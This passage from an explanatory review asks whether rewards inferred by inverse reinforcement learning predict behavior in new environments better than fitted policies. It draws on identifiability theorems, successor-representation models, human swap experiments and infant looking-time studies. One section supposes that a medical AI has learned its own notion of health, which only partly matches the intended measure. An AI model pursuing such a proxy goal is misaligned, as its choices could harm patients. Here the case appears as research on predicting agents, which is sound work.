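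If the agent presses L 88% of the time before the swap, ℓ + x = 2. The agent might care only about X (ℓ = 0, x = 2), only about the button (ℓ = 2, x = 0), or about both. If it presses L 27% of the time after the swap, then ℓ − x = −1. The two equations give ℓ = 0.5 and x = 1.5, so the agent slightly prefers the left button and more strongly prefers X.

The observer can now predict behavior in a third environment, where L leads to X only half the time and R always leads to Y. The log odds of pressing L are ℓ + 0.5x = 1.25, so the observer predicts that L will be pressed 78% of the time. Without the data from after the swap, the observer could only have narrowed this to between 73% and 88%, and only by assuming that neither preference was negative.

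Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out the general case. They assume two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert maximizes the reward plus a bonus for random choices, with a known weight λ. Rolland and colleagues start from an earlier result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that every reward consistent with one expert's policy π has the form

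r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′).

The function v can be any function of the state, and it acts as a potential with its sign reversed. An environment with |S| states therefore leaves |S| values of v undetermined. Setting them all to zero gives r = λ ln π, which again only restates the policy, this time for an agent that chooses at random.

The second expert gives another formula of this kind, with its own policy, dynamics and v. Because the reward is the same, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action. That gives |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behavior in this setup.

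Rolland and colleagues prove that everything else can be recovered exactly when a certain matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where the rank is the number of independent equations. The matrix has one block of rows for each action a:

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. The condition doesn't depend on the experts' policies, so an experimenter who knows the dynamics can check it before collecting any behavior.

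In one simulation by Rolland and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid of 100 cells. Its moves were random 20% of the time in one environment and 40% of the time in the other. The matrix met the condition, and the reward they recovered matched the true one up to a constant. The condition also held in all 100 of their trials with randomly generated dynamics.

### Predicting behavior without identifying the reward

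Some environments never meet the condition. Many contain an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather or the stock market, which changes the same way whatever the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is then enough to identify the reward. For example, an agent may enjoy sunny days, but its choices won't show this because it can't bring them about.

The agent's enjoyment of sunshine also doesn't affect what it will do. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the less demanding question of whether every reward that fits two environments leads to the optimal policy in a third. They prove that this holds exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In terms of the matrix, adding the third environment must raise the rank by exactly |S|.

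In one experiment, an agent moves through a grid where wind pushes it one extra cell in a direction it can't control. Observing experts under different wind patterns narrowed down the reward, but experts beyond the fourth narrowed it no further. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but planning with it produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that no expert had faced.

Another test used an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level that fluctuates by itself. The two observed environments had productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. But the weaker condition held for a third environment with a volatility of 0.6, so the data still determined the firm's behavior there.

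Rolland and colleagues could also recover the reward itself when they assumed that it was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment. Here too, the result depends largely on restricting the possible rewards.

Behavior under a new tax can be easier to predict than behavior under new dynamics. Rolland and colleagues give the Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions, as an example of a change whose effects an economist can't work out from investors' current policy alone. Suppose the experimenter in the two-button example leaves the outcomes in place but charges the agent 1 for each press of L. The log odds of pressing L fall from 2 to 1, so the predicted probability drops from 88% to 73%. The prediction is the same whether the agent likes X or just likes pressing L.

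The same reasoning applies to any known charge or subsidy that doesn't change the dynamics or the discount factor, because the shaping terms still cancel. So even a reward that is badly wrong about the agent's tastes can correctly predict the effect of a charge, whereas the fitted policy can't. But the observer must know the charge's size in the units of the inferred reward, which could be difficult if the charge is in dollars and nothing in the original data involved money.

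### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition is binary, which makes it fragile when the data are noisy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions. The agent earns 1 per step in the second state. In one environment, it lands in the first state with probability 75%, whatever it does. In the other, the probability is 25%, except that one action in the first state raises it slightly.

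The two environments meet the rank condition however small that amount is. But when it is very small, the agent has hardly any reason to prefer one action to another, so it behaves almost randomly, and a reward with the opposite sign fits its behavior nearly as well as the true one. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in the second state, planning with the reversed reward makes it leave, and its return is about 4.81 below the optimum.

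The two-button example shows why. Each environment gives the observer one equation, which is a line on a graph of ℓ against x. The lines ℓ + x = 2 and ℓ − x = −1 cross at a right angle. If each measured log odds is off by up to 0.1, the estimate of x is off by at most 0.1.

Now suppose the experimenter makes L deliver Y instead of X 5% of the time, rather than swapping the outcomes. The log odds become ℓ + 0.95x, and the new line is almost parallel to the old one. To find x, the observer subtracts one measurement from the other and divides by 0.05. The same small errors can now shift the estimate by 4, which is enough to make an agent that likes X by 1.5 appear to dislike it by 2.5.

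Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with *principal angles*, which extend the idea of an angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. Each environment has a space of shaping terms that its data can't rule out. Both spaces contain the constants, so the first principal angle is always zero, and the second one, θ₂, determines how well the reward transfers. If each expert's behavior comes within ε̂ of the optimum for the inferred reward, then a policy planned with that reward loses at most

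ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

in any new environment with the same states and actions. The numbers η and σ depend on details such as how random the experts are and which rewards the observer considers. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

This guarantee is strong in theory, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the bound tends to be large unless ε̂ is very small. The bound describes the worst case, so actual transfer may be better. They tested transfer in a grid with one expert facing a north wind and another an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

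Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can still guarantee approximate transfer from only one environment if the new dynamics are close enough to the original. In the two-button example, when L fails 5% of the time, the observer can predict that the agent will press L between 87% and 88% of the time without knowing how much it likes X or the button (again assuming that neither preference is negative). But the fitted policy also predicts 88%, so a correct prediction after such a small change would do little to show that the reward explains more than the policy does.

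### Choosing which environments to observe

When demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to gather them in the environments where they will narrow down the reward most. Villin and colleagues propose a method that first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

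If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert's degree of randomness is known, the error provably shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. For an environment outside the available set, a second error can remain however many demonstrations there are, because behavior there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then measured its largest loss of return over 1,000 new environments. They used one set of training environments that all differed from one another by about the same amount, and another in which some were similar and others very different. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

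| Method | Equally different environments | Mixed environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, same but after a first pass through all of them | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation designed to cope with varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

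With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL did worse than behavioral cloning on both sets. An inferred reward can therefore transfer worse than a fitted policy, even when the experts are maximizing a reward, as these simulated ones were. IRL did better when it had demonstrations from several environments, but in the mixed set its advantage was small unless the method chose the environments well. A policy trained under varied dynamics can sometimes come fairly close, as the score of 4.91 shows.

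Some of the most informative environments were ones where the expert failed. In a test with 100 random mazes, the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could still reach. Without the first pass, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100.

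### Averaging over every reward that fits

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) address cases where there is no second environment to observe and no good reason to restrict the reward. They propose averaging over the rewards that fit the observed behavior and planning with this average, which they call the *centroid*. They argue that choosing an arbitrary reward that fits is too optimistic, and that preparing for the worst one can be too cautious.

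The result depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behavior. They instead choose a range of rewards that gives every deterministic policy the same weight.

The centroid, the average of all the rewards that fit, is the expert's policy in another form. For a perfectly optimizing expert, it is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visited. If the expert visited every state, this is Armstrong and Mindermann's R_π. For a softmax expert, the centroid is a version of ln π.

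A policy planned with the centroid can still adapt when the expert visited only some of the states, because the planner can try to return to those states. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this on a 10-by-10 grid, where an expert takes a few steps to the right and then stops. In the new environment, the controls are reversed, so the action for moving left moves the agent right. They compare the policy planned with the centroid to one chosen to match, as closely as possible, how often the expert took each action in each state.

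The two behaved quite similarly. Both tried to repeat the expert's actions where the expert had taken them, even though those actions now had the opposite effect. If the expert's aim had been to reach the cell where it stopped, repeating its actions would be a mistake. Lazzati and Metelli note that earlier researchers found that ln π can lead to errors in new environments and added assumptions to get a more transferable reward.

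The centroid is a reasonable answer for an observer with no other information. But it gives little support to the idea that inferring a reward is by itself a way to predict behavior in new environments, because without added assumptions or further environments, the average reward mostly reproduces what the policy already contained.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer may know exactly what an agent wants and still be unable to predict its choice. In the results so far, the agent knew the dynamics of each environment, and the observer knew that it did. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, drop this assumption and consider agents that act on a *world model* (an internal picture of what causes what) that the observer can't see.

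In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to be healthy. It has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of health and blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. The first four rows of the table show what everyone can observe before this change.

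| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure, healthy | 20% | 40% |
| Good blood pressure, not healthy | 20% | 0% |
| Poor blood pressure, healthy | 20% | 20% |
| Poor blood pressure, not healthy | 40% | 40% |
| Healthy if the drug gives everyone good blood pressure, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Healthy if the drug gives everyone good blood pressure, second world model | 80% | 40% |

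Both world models fit the observations perfectly. An AI with the first one will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. The choices differ because 60% of the original patients had poor blood pressure, and nobody has seen how those patients would respond to each treatment if the drug improved their blood pressure.

The observations limit the share of people who will be healthy under each treatment. With treatment 1, the share is at least 40%, because those who already had good blood pressure and were healthy will be healthy, and it could be as high as 100%. With treatment 0, it is between 20% and 80%. The AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 can therefore be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since this range includes negative and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

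Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this. An observer can rule out a decision only if some other decision is better under every world model that fits the data. Observing the AI in more environments can let the observer rule out more decisions. In this example, the observer could learn much more by watching the AI after it has seen how some patients respond to the second drug.

If the observer is also unsure about the goal, the range widens. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. The lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the range extends from −1 to 1, so its past behavior doesn't rule out any value.

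## Which changes to an environment can tell a reward from a policy?

An experimenter can change an agent's starting point, the dynamics, the available options or the value of an outcome. A reward and a stored policy often lead to the same prediction after a change of starting point or options, but usually to different ones after a change of dynamics or values. But an agent can also adapt to some changes without planning, by using a *successor representation*, a set of stored expectations about which states it will visit later. Peter Dayan introduced the idea in 1993.

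### Three models of one choice

An agent at a fork can enter room S1 or room S2. S1 leads to X, worth 10. S2 has exits to Y, worth 1, and Z, worth 0. The agent enters S1 whenever it starts at the fork, and in the few runs that begin in S2, it goes to Y.

A stored policy is a list of these habits. A planner works out the best route from the dynamics and the values. A successor representation is in between. For each state s, it stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in every other state s′ if it keeps behaving as before. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write this as

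M(s, s′) = the expected sum of γᵗ over the time steps t that the agent spends in s′ after starting in s,

and the value of a state is then V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

Without discounting, the entries for S1 are 1 for X and 0 for Y and Z. The entries for S2 are 1 for Y and 0 for X and Z. Room S1 is therefore worth 10 and room S2 is worth 1, so all three models predict a choice of S1.

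Now the experimenter swaps the values, so X is worth 1 and Y is worth 10. The agent learns this by being placed at X and Y, without passing through the rooms. The successor representation combines the old expectations with the new values, which gives 1 for S1 and 10 for S2. The agent therefore correctly switches to S2.

If the experimenter instead keeps the values and swaps the transitions, S1 leads to Y and the first exit of S2 leads to X. The successor representation's old expectations still give 10 for S1 and 1 for S2, so it still chooses S1, which is now the worse room. The planner chooses S2 after either swap, provided its model includes the change, and the stored policy chooses S1 after both.

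An agent that uses the successor representation can recover by relearning its expectations. If each run moves an expectation 30% of the way toward what happened, the expectation of reaching X from S1 falls from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.49. After two runs through each room, S1 is worth 5.41 and S2 is worth 5.59, so the agent switches to S2. But if the agent only enters S1, the value of S1 falls toward 1 without dropping below the outdated value of S2, so the agent does not switch. How fast people relearn depends on how they update these expectations. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) point out in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that researchers have mostly assumed one learning rule without testing it against others.

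A change in value can also make an agent that uses a successor representation choose badly. Suppose everything is back to normal except that Z is now worth 30, and the agent learns this by being placed there. A planner goes to S2 and then to Z. In the successor representation, the entry for reaching Z from S2 is 0, because the agent always left S2 for Y. An agent using it therefore still values S2 at 1 and chooses S1. Russek and colleagues call this *policy revaluation*, because the agent must revise what it would do in S2 before it can choose well at the fork.

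| Change | Stored policy | Successor representation | Planner with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts in S2 | Exit to Y | Exit to Y | Exit to Y |
| S1 closes | S2 | S2 | S2 |
| S1 closes, and a new door leads to X or Y with equal probability | No entry for the door | No entry for the door | New door |
| X and Y swap values | S1 | S2 | S2 |
| S1 and S2 swap destinations | S1 | S1 | S2 |
| Z becomes worth 30 | S1 | S1 | S2 |

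The planner makes the best choice in every row, but it is the best *forecast* only if the agent makes that choice too.

Russek and colleagues simulated similar failures in grid mazes based on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In one simulation, an agent learns the shortest path to a reward, and then a barrier blocks that path. The agent learns about the barrier only by being placed next to it, which updates its successor expectations for that spot but not for the start of the maze. On its next run, it therefore heads for the barrier, whereas a planner takes the detour.

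They also simulated an agent that learns individual transitions and, before each choice, recomputes which states it expects to visit, assuming it will keep following its old policy. This agent takes the detour too, but it misses a larger reward in a part of the maze it used to avoid. Adapting to new dynamics therefore doesn't establish full planning. To test for that, an experimenter also needs to put a reward somewhere the old policy rarely went.

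But an agent that replays past experiences between choices can pass all of these tests. In the simulation with the avoided reward, the agent made 10,000 replayed updates before it chose. With too little replay, it adapts only to simpler changes in value. A rest before the test could therefore make an agent look more like a planner.

### Changes on which a policy and a reward agree

As in Skalse and Abate's result on starting states, starting the agent in a new state is a weak test if the policy already covers every state, because the new start only determines which of the policy's entries the agent uses first.

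A new starting point is more informative when the policy has no records for it. In the robot benchmark by Toyer and colleagues, the positions of the blocks are part of the state, so rearranging them starts the robot in a state that the demonstrations may never have covered. The cloned policies did badly when the blocks were rearranged. But a policy fitted to more arrangements might have done well, so such a failure may be due to a lack of data.

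Closing an option can be just as uninformative. Suppose a softmax agent with sensitivity 1 faces three doors worth 2, 1 and 0. It chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the experimenter closes the best door, the softmax rule predicts that the agent will choose the next best one 73% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the values can get the same answer from the recorded frequencies by dividing 24 by 24 + 9.

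Closing an option further along is more useful. If the exit from S1 to X closes, S1 becomes a dead end, but an agent using the stored policy or the successor representation still goes there from the fork. Seen from the fork, the closure amounts to a change in dynamics.

Adding a new option separates the models in a different way. In the table, the new door is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the planner prefers it to S2. The stored policy makes no prediction about a door the agent has never seen, unless the observer adds a rule for unfamiliar doors. The planner's prediction also requires knowing where the door leads, and the door must lead to outcomes whose values the observer has already inferred.

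### What people do after a swap

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on swaps of values and transitions in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this design. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each sequence followed by a different reward. They then see only the last two pictures of each sequence, and either the rewards swap or the third pictures swap and keep their old rewards. Finally, they choose between the first pictures of the two sequences, which they have not seen since the change.

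Swapping the rewards and swapping the transitions both reverse which first picture is better. People adapted better to the reward swap, as a successor representation predicts. But they also had some success after the transition swap, so a pure successor representation doesn't fit the results. The participants may have combined one with planning.

A larger preregistered study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), included the test with an avoided outcome. Half of the 520 people recruited online were high-risk drinkers. Participants searched for cash in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar, each with ten states and four possible paths. After 24 learning trials from the first state, they had nine trials that started partway through, where they could discover a change. They then made five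 choices from the first state without feedback.

Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the odds of changing paths were about 1,190 times as high after a change in reward as after a change in transitions. A rise from 3% to 97% multiplies the odds by about 1,000, so this ratio is less extreme than it sounds. After the transitions changed, these participants did not switch significantly more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same (odds ratio 1.30, p = 0.86). Across all 520 participants, the odds were 25 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change.

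The participants adapted to a new reward in a place they had learned to avoid about as well as they adapted to the other changes in reward. If they had also failed to find this reward, these results would be good evidence for a successor representation. Musial and colleagues consider two explanations for how well they adapted.

One possible explanation is that people plan but learn about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards. The other is that their successor representation assumes random choices instead of the choices they had learned. Each participant had to try all four paths once at the beginning, which could have produced such a representation. In the example with two rooms, random choices would give S2 an expectation of 0.5 each for Y and Z. When Z becomes worth 30, S2 is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 30 = 15.5, which is more than the 10 for S1. After the transitions swap, a person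 using the same representation would still wrongly choose S1.

Musial and colleagues favor the random-choice explanation, partly because it fits the choices somewhat better and partly because people responded faster after a change in transitions, when a planner would have had more to work out. They acknowledge that their data don't rule out the slow-learning planner. More trials after the change could help distinguish the two explanations, because the planner would gradually learn the new transitions, whereas the successor representation would not improve at the first state.

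The odds ratio between the changes in reward and transitions also depended on the setting. It was 73 in the apartment and 9 in the bar, where people seemed to rely more on stored values. High-risk and low-risk drinkers did not differ in this respect. So a change of setting alone may alter how an agent turns the same reward into behavior.

### Policies that take the environment as an input

So far the stored policy has used only the agent's location, so it could not respond to a change elsewhere. A policy that also receives a description of the environment can adapt to such a change. A planner with a fixed reward is a policy of this kind, because it computes behavior from the dynamics it is given. A broad enough class of policies therefore includes every reward model, and no set of cross-environment tests can refute the whole class.

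In the two-route maze from earlier, whether the gate distinguishes the reward model from a policy depends on how the policy responds to route length. Let d be the number of steps the short route saves, and suppose a policy sets the log odds of choosing it to a + b·d. In the original maze, d is 2 and the log odds are 2, so a + 2b = 2. The gate changes d to −2. If a = 0 and b = 1, the policy predicts that the short route will be chosen 12% of the time, as the reward model does. If a = 2 and b = 0, it predicts 88%.

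The reward model reached 12% by assuming that the animal has no fixed preference for either corridor. If the observer makes the same assumption for the policy, a is 0 and b is the step cost times the sensitivity. The two models then have the same formula, so a test at the gate can only check their shared assumption. They differ again if the experimenter builds a maze with several forks in a row. A planner using the reward can add up the steps along each route, but the policy's formula needs new inputs and probably new records.

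A policy can also adapt by using recent events as cues. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes simulated agents on a task in which action A leads to state *a* 80% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally swap. A planner that chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward there becomes more likely to choose B next, because B usually leads to *b*. Experimenters often treat this pattern as a sign of planning.

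Two of the simulated agents did not look ahead at the consequences of their actions. One produced the pattern with a fixed rule: choose A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B otherwise. The other estimated which state was currently better and took a fixed action for each state. It earned about as much as the planner and behaved very similarly.

More detailed analysis could distinguish the agents. The one with the fixed rule responded only to the last trial, while the planner's choices also reflected earlier trials. When Akam and colleagues fitted each model to each agent's choices, the model that had generated the choices fitted best. But an experimenter who compared the planner only with a simple habit would have missed alternatives such as the fixed rule. Such rules are also easiest to learn when the rewards swap many times during training, so a change the agent has never experienced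 is a better test.

How well a policy handles a changed environment also depends on how it gets information about that environment. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained artificial agents that rely on successor predictions. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot walks in wind from different directions. An agent given an arbitrary label for each wind scored 780 in the training winds but only 50 in new ones. An agent using their best method, which infers a description of the dynamics from a short stretch of random movement, scored 740 in the training winds and 640 in new ones. In a maze task, the agent given labels scored 0.92 in training environments and 0.08 in new ones, while the agent using the inferred description scored 0.88 and 0.55.

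The policy can store a separate answer for each environment if it is given a label, but it needs a useful description to generalize. These agents also received the reward for each task, so their success doesn't establish that a policy fitted without any goal would do as well. Their success is still a reason not to assume that only explicit planning can handle new dynamics.

A capable enough policy may even contain the information a planner needs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a diverse enough set of simple goals, an accurate model of its environment can be recovered from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments the agent can't fully observe. But these theorems vary the goal within an environment, so they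 don't rule out an agent that encodes a building's corridors perfectly and still fails to react when someone installs a gate.

### What a fair comparison must fix in advance

For any reward model, some policy can make the same predictions, so an observer has to choose which policies to compare it with before seeing the new behavior. A policy that uses only the agent's location is a reasonable baseline, but beating it shows only that the agent responded to the change in roughly the predicted way. A stronger comparison would include a successor representation, a rule based on recent events, and a flexible policy that receives the same features of the environment as the reward model. Large networks trained on many people's choices across many tasks should also be included.

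The models should also receive the same information, including past records. If the planner is told that the gate adds four steps, the rival policy should be given this information too. In the equally different environments that Villin and colleagues simulated, IRL with varied demonstrations had a much smaller advantage over an imitation method designed for varied dynamics than over a policy cloned from a single environment. The observer must also decide what to assume the agent knows, because a planner using an outdated model of the dynamics can make the same choice as a stored policy.

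Finally, the observer has to specify which parameters may change. With everything fixed, the reward model predicts 12% short choices at the gate. If the observer can refit the sensitivity afterwards, the model can match any result up to 50%, so a result of 40% would no longer count against it. If the observer could refit the policy's single probability, the policy would match any result. The cleanest comparison fixes every parameter before the test. If there is a good reason to refit a parameter, such as an animal becoming more distracted in the new maze, the observer can estimate it from a few separate runs and allow the rival a similar adjustment.

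An experimenter who changes only the dynamics also assumes that the agent's reward stays fixed, and this can be wrong. Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, had people move through a grid toward one of several possible goals, using keys whose effects differed between contexts. In one experiment, each arrangement of the keys always came with the same goal during training, and people then tended to use the arrangement to guess the goal in new contexts. When training showed no such link, people were more likely to transfer what they knew about the keys and the goals separately. Changing the keys may therefore also change which goal people expect to be rewarded for reaching, in which case a wrong prediction would be weak evidence against the originally inferred reward.

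## Do people predict others from inferred goals or from past actions?

The observer in the two-route maze is a scientist choosing a model, but ordinary people also watch others and form expectations about what they will do next. To study what these expectations are based on, psychologists show people an agent in one situation, change the situation, and record what those people expect the agent to do.

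These experiments study how observers think about agents. The agent is often a cartoon circle or a computer-controlled monster that moves as the experimenters programmed it to. Even if observers predict its behavior by reasoning from a goal, that doesn't show that real people or animals have the rewards others infer for them. Showing that would take evidence about the actors themselves.

### Removing a barrier

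In a well-known 1995 experiment of this kind, György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation of a circle jumping over an obstacle to reach another object. The size of the obstacle varied, and the circle always took close to the shortest path over it. The experimenters repeated the animation until the infants lost interest (*habituation*). Then they moved the obstacle out of the way and showed two endings. In one, the circle made its usual jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the object, which it had never done before.

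An infant who expects the circle to repeat its past actions should expect the jump, while one who thinks the circle is trying to reach the object, and expects it to take an efficient route, should expect the straight path. The experimenters measured how long the infants looked at each ending, assuming that infants look longer at unexpected events. The infants looked longer at the jump.

The infants might simply have liked watching jumps. To check this, the experimenters showed a second group the same jumps during habituation, but with no obstacle in the circle's path. According to *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2006), this group looked equally long at both endings. So the infants' expectations depended on whether the circle had a reason to jump during habituation.

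*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) summarizes similar evidence from 9-month-olds. It calls their interpretation of actions *teleological*, meaning that infants explain an action by the goal it serves, without necessarily attributing thoughts to the agent. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) says that infants in this line of research could use any two of the environment, the action and the goal to infer the third.

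But infants could pass the removed-barrier test without any general idea of efficiency. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, list several ways. Infants might expect agents to move in straight lines when nothing blocks them. They might learn during the experiment that this agent is efficient. Or they might notice that the agent jumps just high enough to clear the barrier, which amounts to a policy that takes the barrier's height as an input.

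Liu and Spelke tested these possibilities with three groups of 20 six-month-olds. The first group watched an agent jump 9.5, 8.5 and 6.5 units high over barriers of 6, 5 and 3 units. Then the agent jumped either 4.5 or 9.5 units high over a barrier of only 1 unit. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.24 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.35 seconds, although they had seen only the high jump before.

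A rule about straight lines can't explain this result, because both paths were curved. The rule about clearing the barrier still can, because every jump during habituation was 3.5 units higher than its barrier, and so was the low jump in the test.

In another of their experiments, infants first saw the agent make the same jumps while the barriers stood beyond its goal, so it had no reason to jump. When a low barrier then blocked the agent's way, the infants still expected the low jump. The earlier, needless jumps couldn't have taught them that this agent was efficient. They could still have noticed that higher jumps went with higher barriers, but this would have been harder to learn when the barriers weren't in the way.

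### How much looking times can show

The effect in studies like these is real but small on average. Across 15 papers with 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months, infants looked longer at inefficient actions by about 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of this size is easy to miss with 20 infants, so a single study that small is weak evidence whether or not it finds the effect.

Looking times are also hard to interpret, because infants look longer both at things that are new to them and at things they don't expect. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) examined both effects in a preregistered meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They note that scholars have long questioned how reliable looking times are and what they mean.

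The removed-barrier test controls for novelty fairly well. Infants had already seen the jump but not the straight path, so a preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the straight path. The same is true of Liu and Spelke's high and low jumps. However, infants who had not yet tired of the familiar event might still prefer to look at it, which is one reason the control group matters.

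### Swapping two toys

In 1998 the developmental psychologist Amanda Woodward tested infants on a simpler change. Nine-month-olds watched a person repeatedly reach for the same one of two toys. After the infants habituated, she swapped the toys' positions. The person then reached either along the old path to the other toy or along a new path to the original toy. The infants looked longer when the person grasped the other toy.

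The experiment resembles the two-button example, with the direction of the reach as the button and the toy as the outcome. The infants' expectations after the swap match the predictions of a reward for the toy.

Six-month-olds also show this pattern, and many labs have replicated it. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up by themselves, look at the two events for about the same amount of time. This might suggest that infants must reach for things themselves before they can recognize the goal of another person's reach, but Woo (2023) argues in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that they can infer such goals without any experience of reaching.

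Woodward's test rules out the simplest form of copying, in which infants expect the hand to return to the same place. But infants could pass it without thinking about planning. An infant who has learned only that this hand goes with this toy would also be surprised when the hand grasps the other one. The rule "grasp the bear" is a policy too, and it works wherever the bear is. The removed-barrier test is harder to pass with such a rule, because the circle reaches the same object in both endings and only the route differs.

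Where infants look *before* an action finishes is more direct evidence of prediction. But an infant who has seen the same reach several times can anticipate its end from the path alone, so experimenters have to swap the objects here too. In one such experiment, described by Ganglmayer (2019), the hand stopped before it had clearly moved toward either object, and infants looked ahead to the familiar object in its new place. Another team got different results using a similar method with an animated fish that swam behind a screen. The evidence that infants look longer at a changed goal is therefore stronger than the evidence that they predict the goal in advance.

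### Inferring a preference from effort

In both tests, the agent always pursued the same goal. It is harder to work out which of two goals an agent prefers when it has pursued both equally often. Liu, Ullman and colleagues, in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), tested whether infants can do this from how much effort the agent was willing to make for each.

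An agent first jumped over a low barrier to reach a square but refused to jump over a medium one. It jumped over the medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused a high one. Liu and colleagues assume that an agent acts to maximize its utility U, the reward of the goal minus the cost of the action:

U = R(goal) − C(action)

Suppose jumping the three barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and the agent jumps only when the goal is worth more than the effort. The square must then be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the triangle between 2 and 3. When both take equal effort to reach, the agent should choose the triangle.

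A count of past actions does not predict which target the agent will choose, because the agent had approached each equally often, refused each equally often, and never chosen between them. In the test, it stood on level ground halfway between the square and the triangle, so the barriers no longer mattered. The infants looked longer when it chose the square than when it chose the triangle.

Higher barriers also meant longer and faster jumps, which infants might have associated with the triangle without thinking about effort. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness in a second experiment, and with gaps of different widths in a third, which they preregistered. The table gives the average looking times, along with those from the first experiment by Liu and Spelke.

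| What varied | Age | Infants | Less efficient or less preferred choice | More efficient or preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of jump over a new, low barrier | 6 months | 20 | 16.24 s | 11.35 s |
| Height of barriers before the choice | 10 months | 24 | 28.41 s | 21.79 s |
| Steepness of ramps before the choice | 10 months | 24 | 30.94 s | 27.05 s |
| Width of gaps before the choice | 10 months | 32 | 23.05 s | 17.47 s |

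Each difference is statistically significant, although the tests for the ramps and gaps were one-tailed. The experiments included 80 infants in all, and height, steepness and width have little in common besides effort, so this is fairly good evidence that something like effort guided the infants' expectations. Liu and colleagues also compared computer models of these and earlier infant results, and only a model that combined general costs and rewards accounted for all of them.

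A simpler rule remains possible, such as "an agent prefers whatever it overcame the bigger obstacle for". A test with unequal costs would distinguish this rule from a calculation of utility. For example, if the triangle were worth 2.5, the square were worth 1.5, and reaching the triangle cost 2 more, a utility calculation would predict that the agent chooses the square, while the simpler rule would still predict the triangle.

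### The inverse-planning equation

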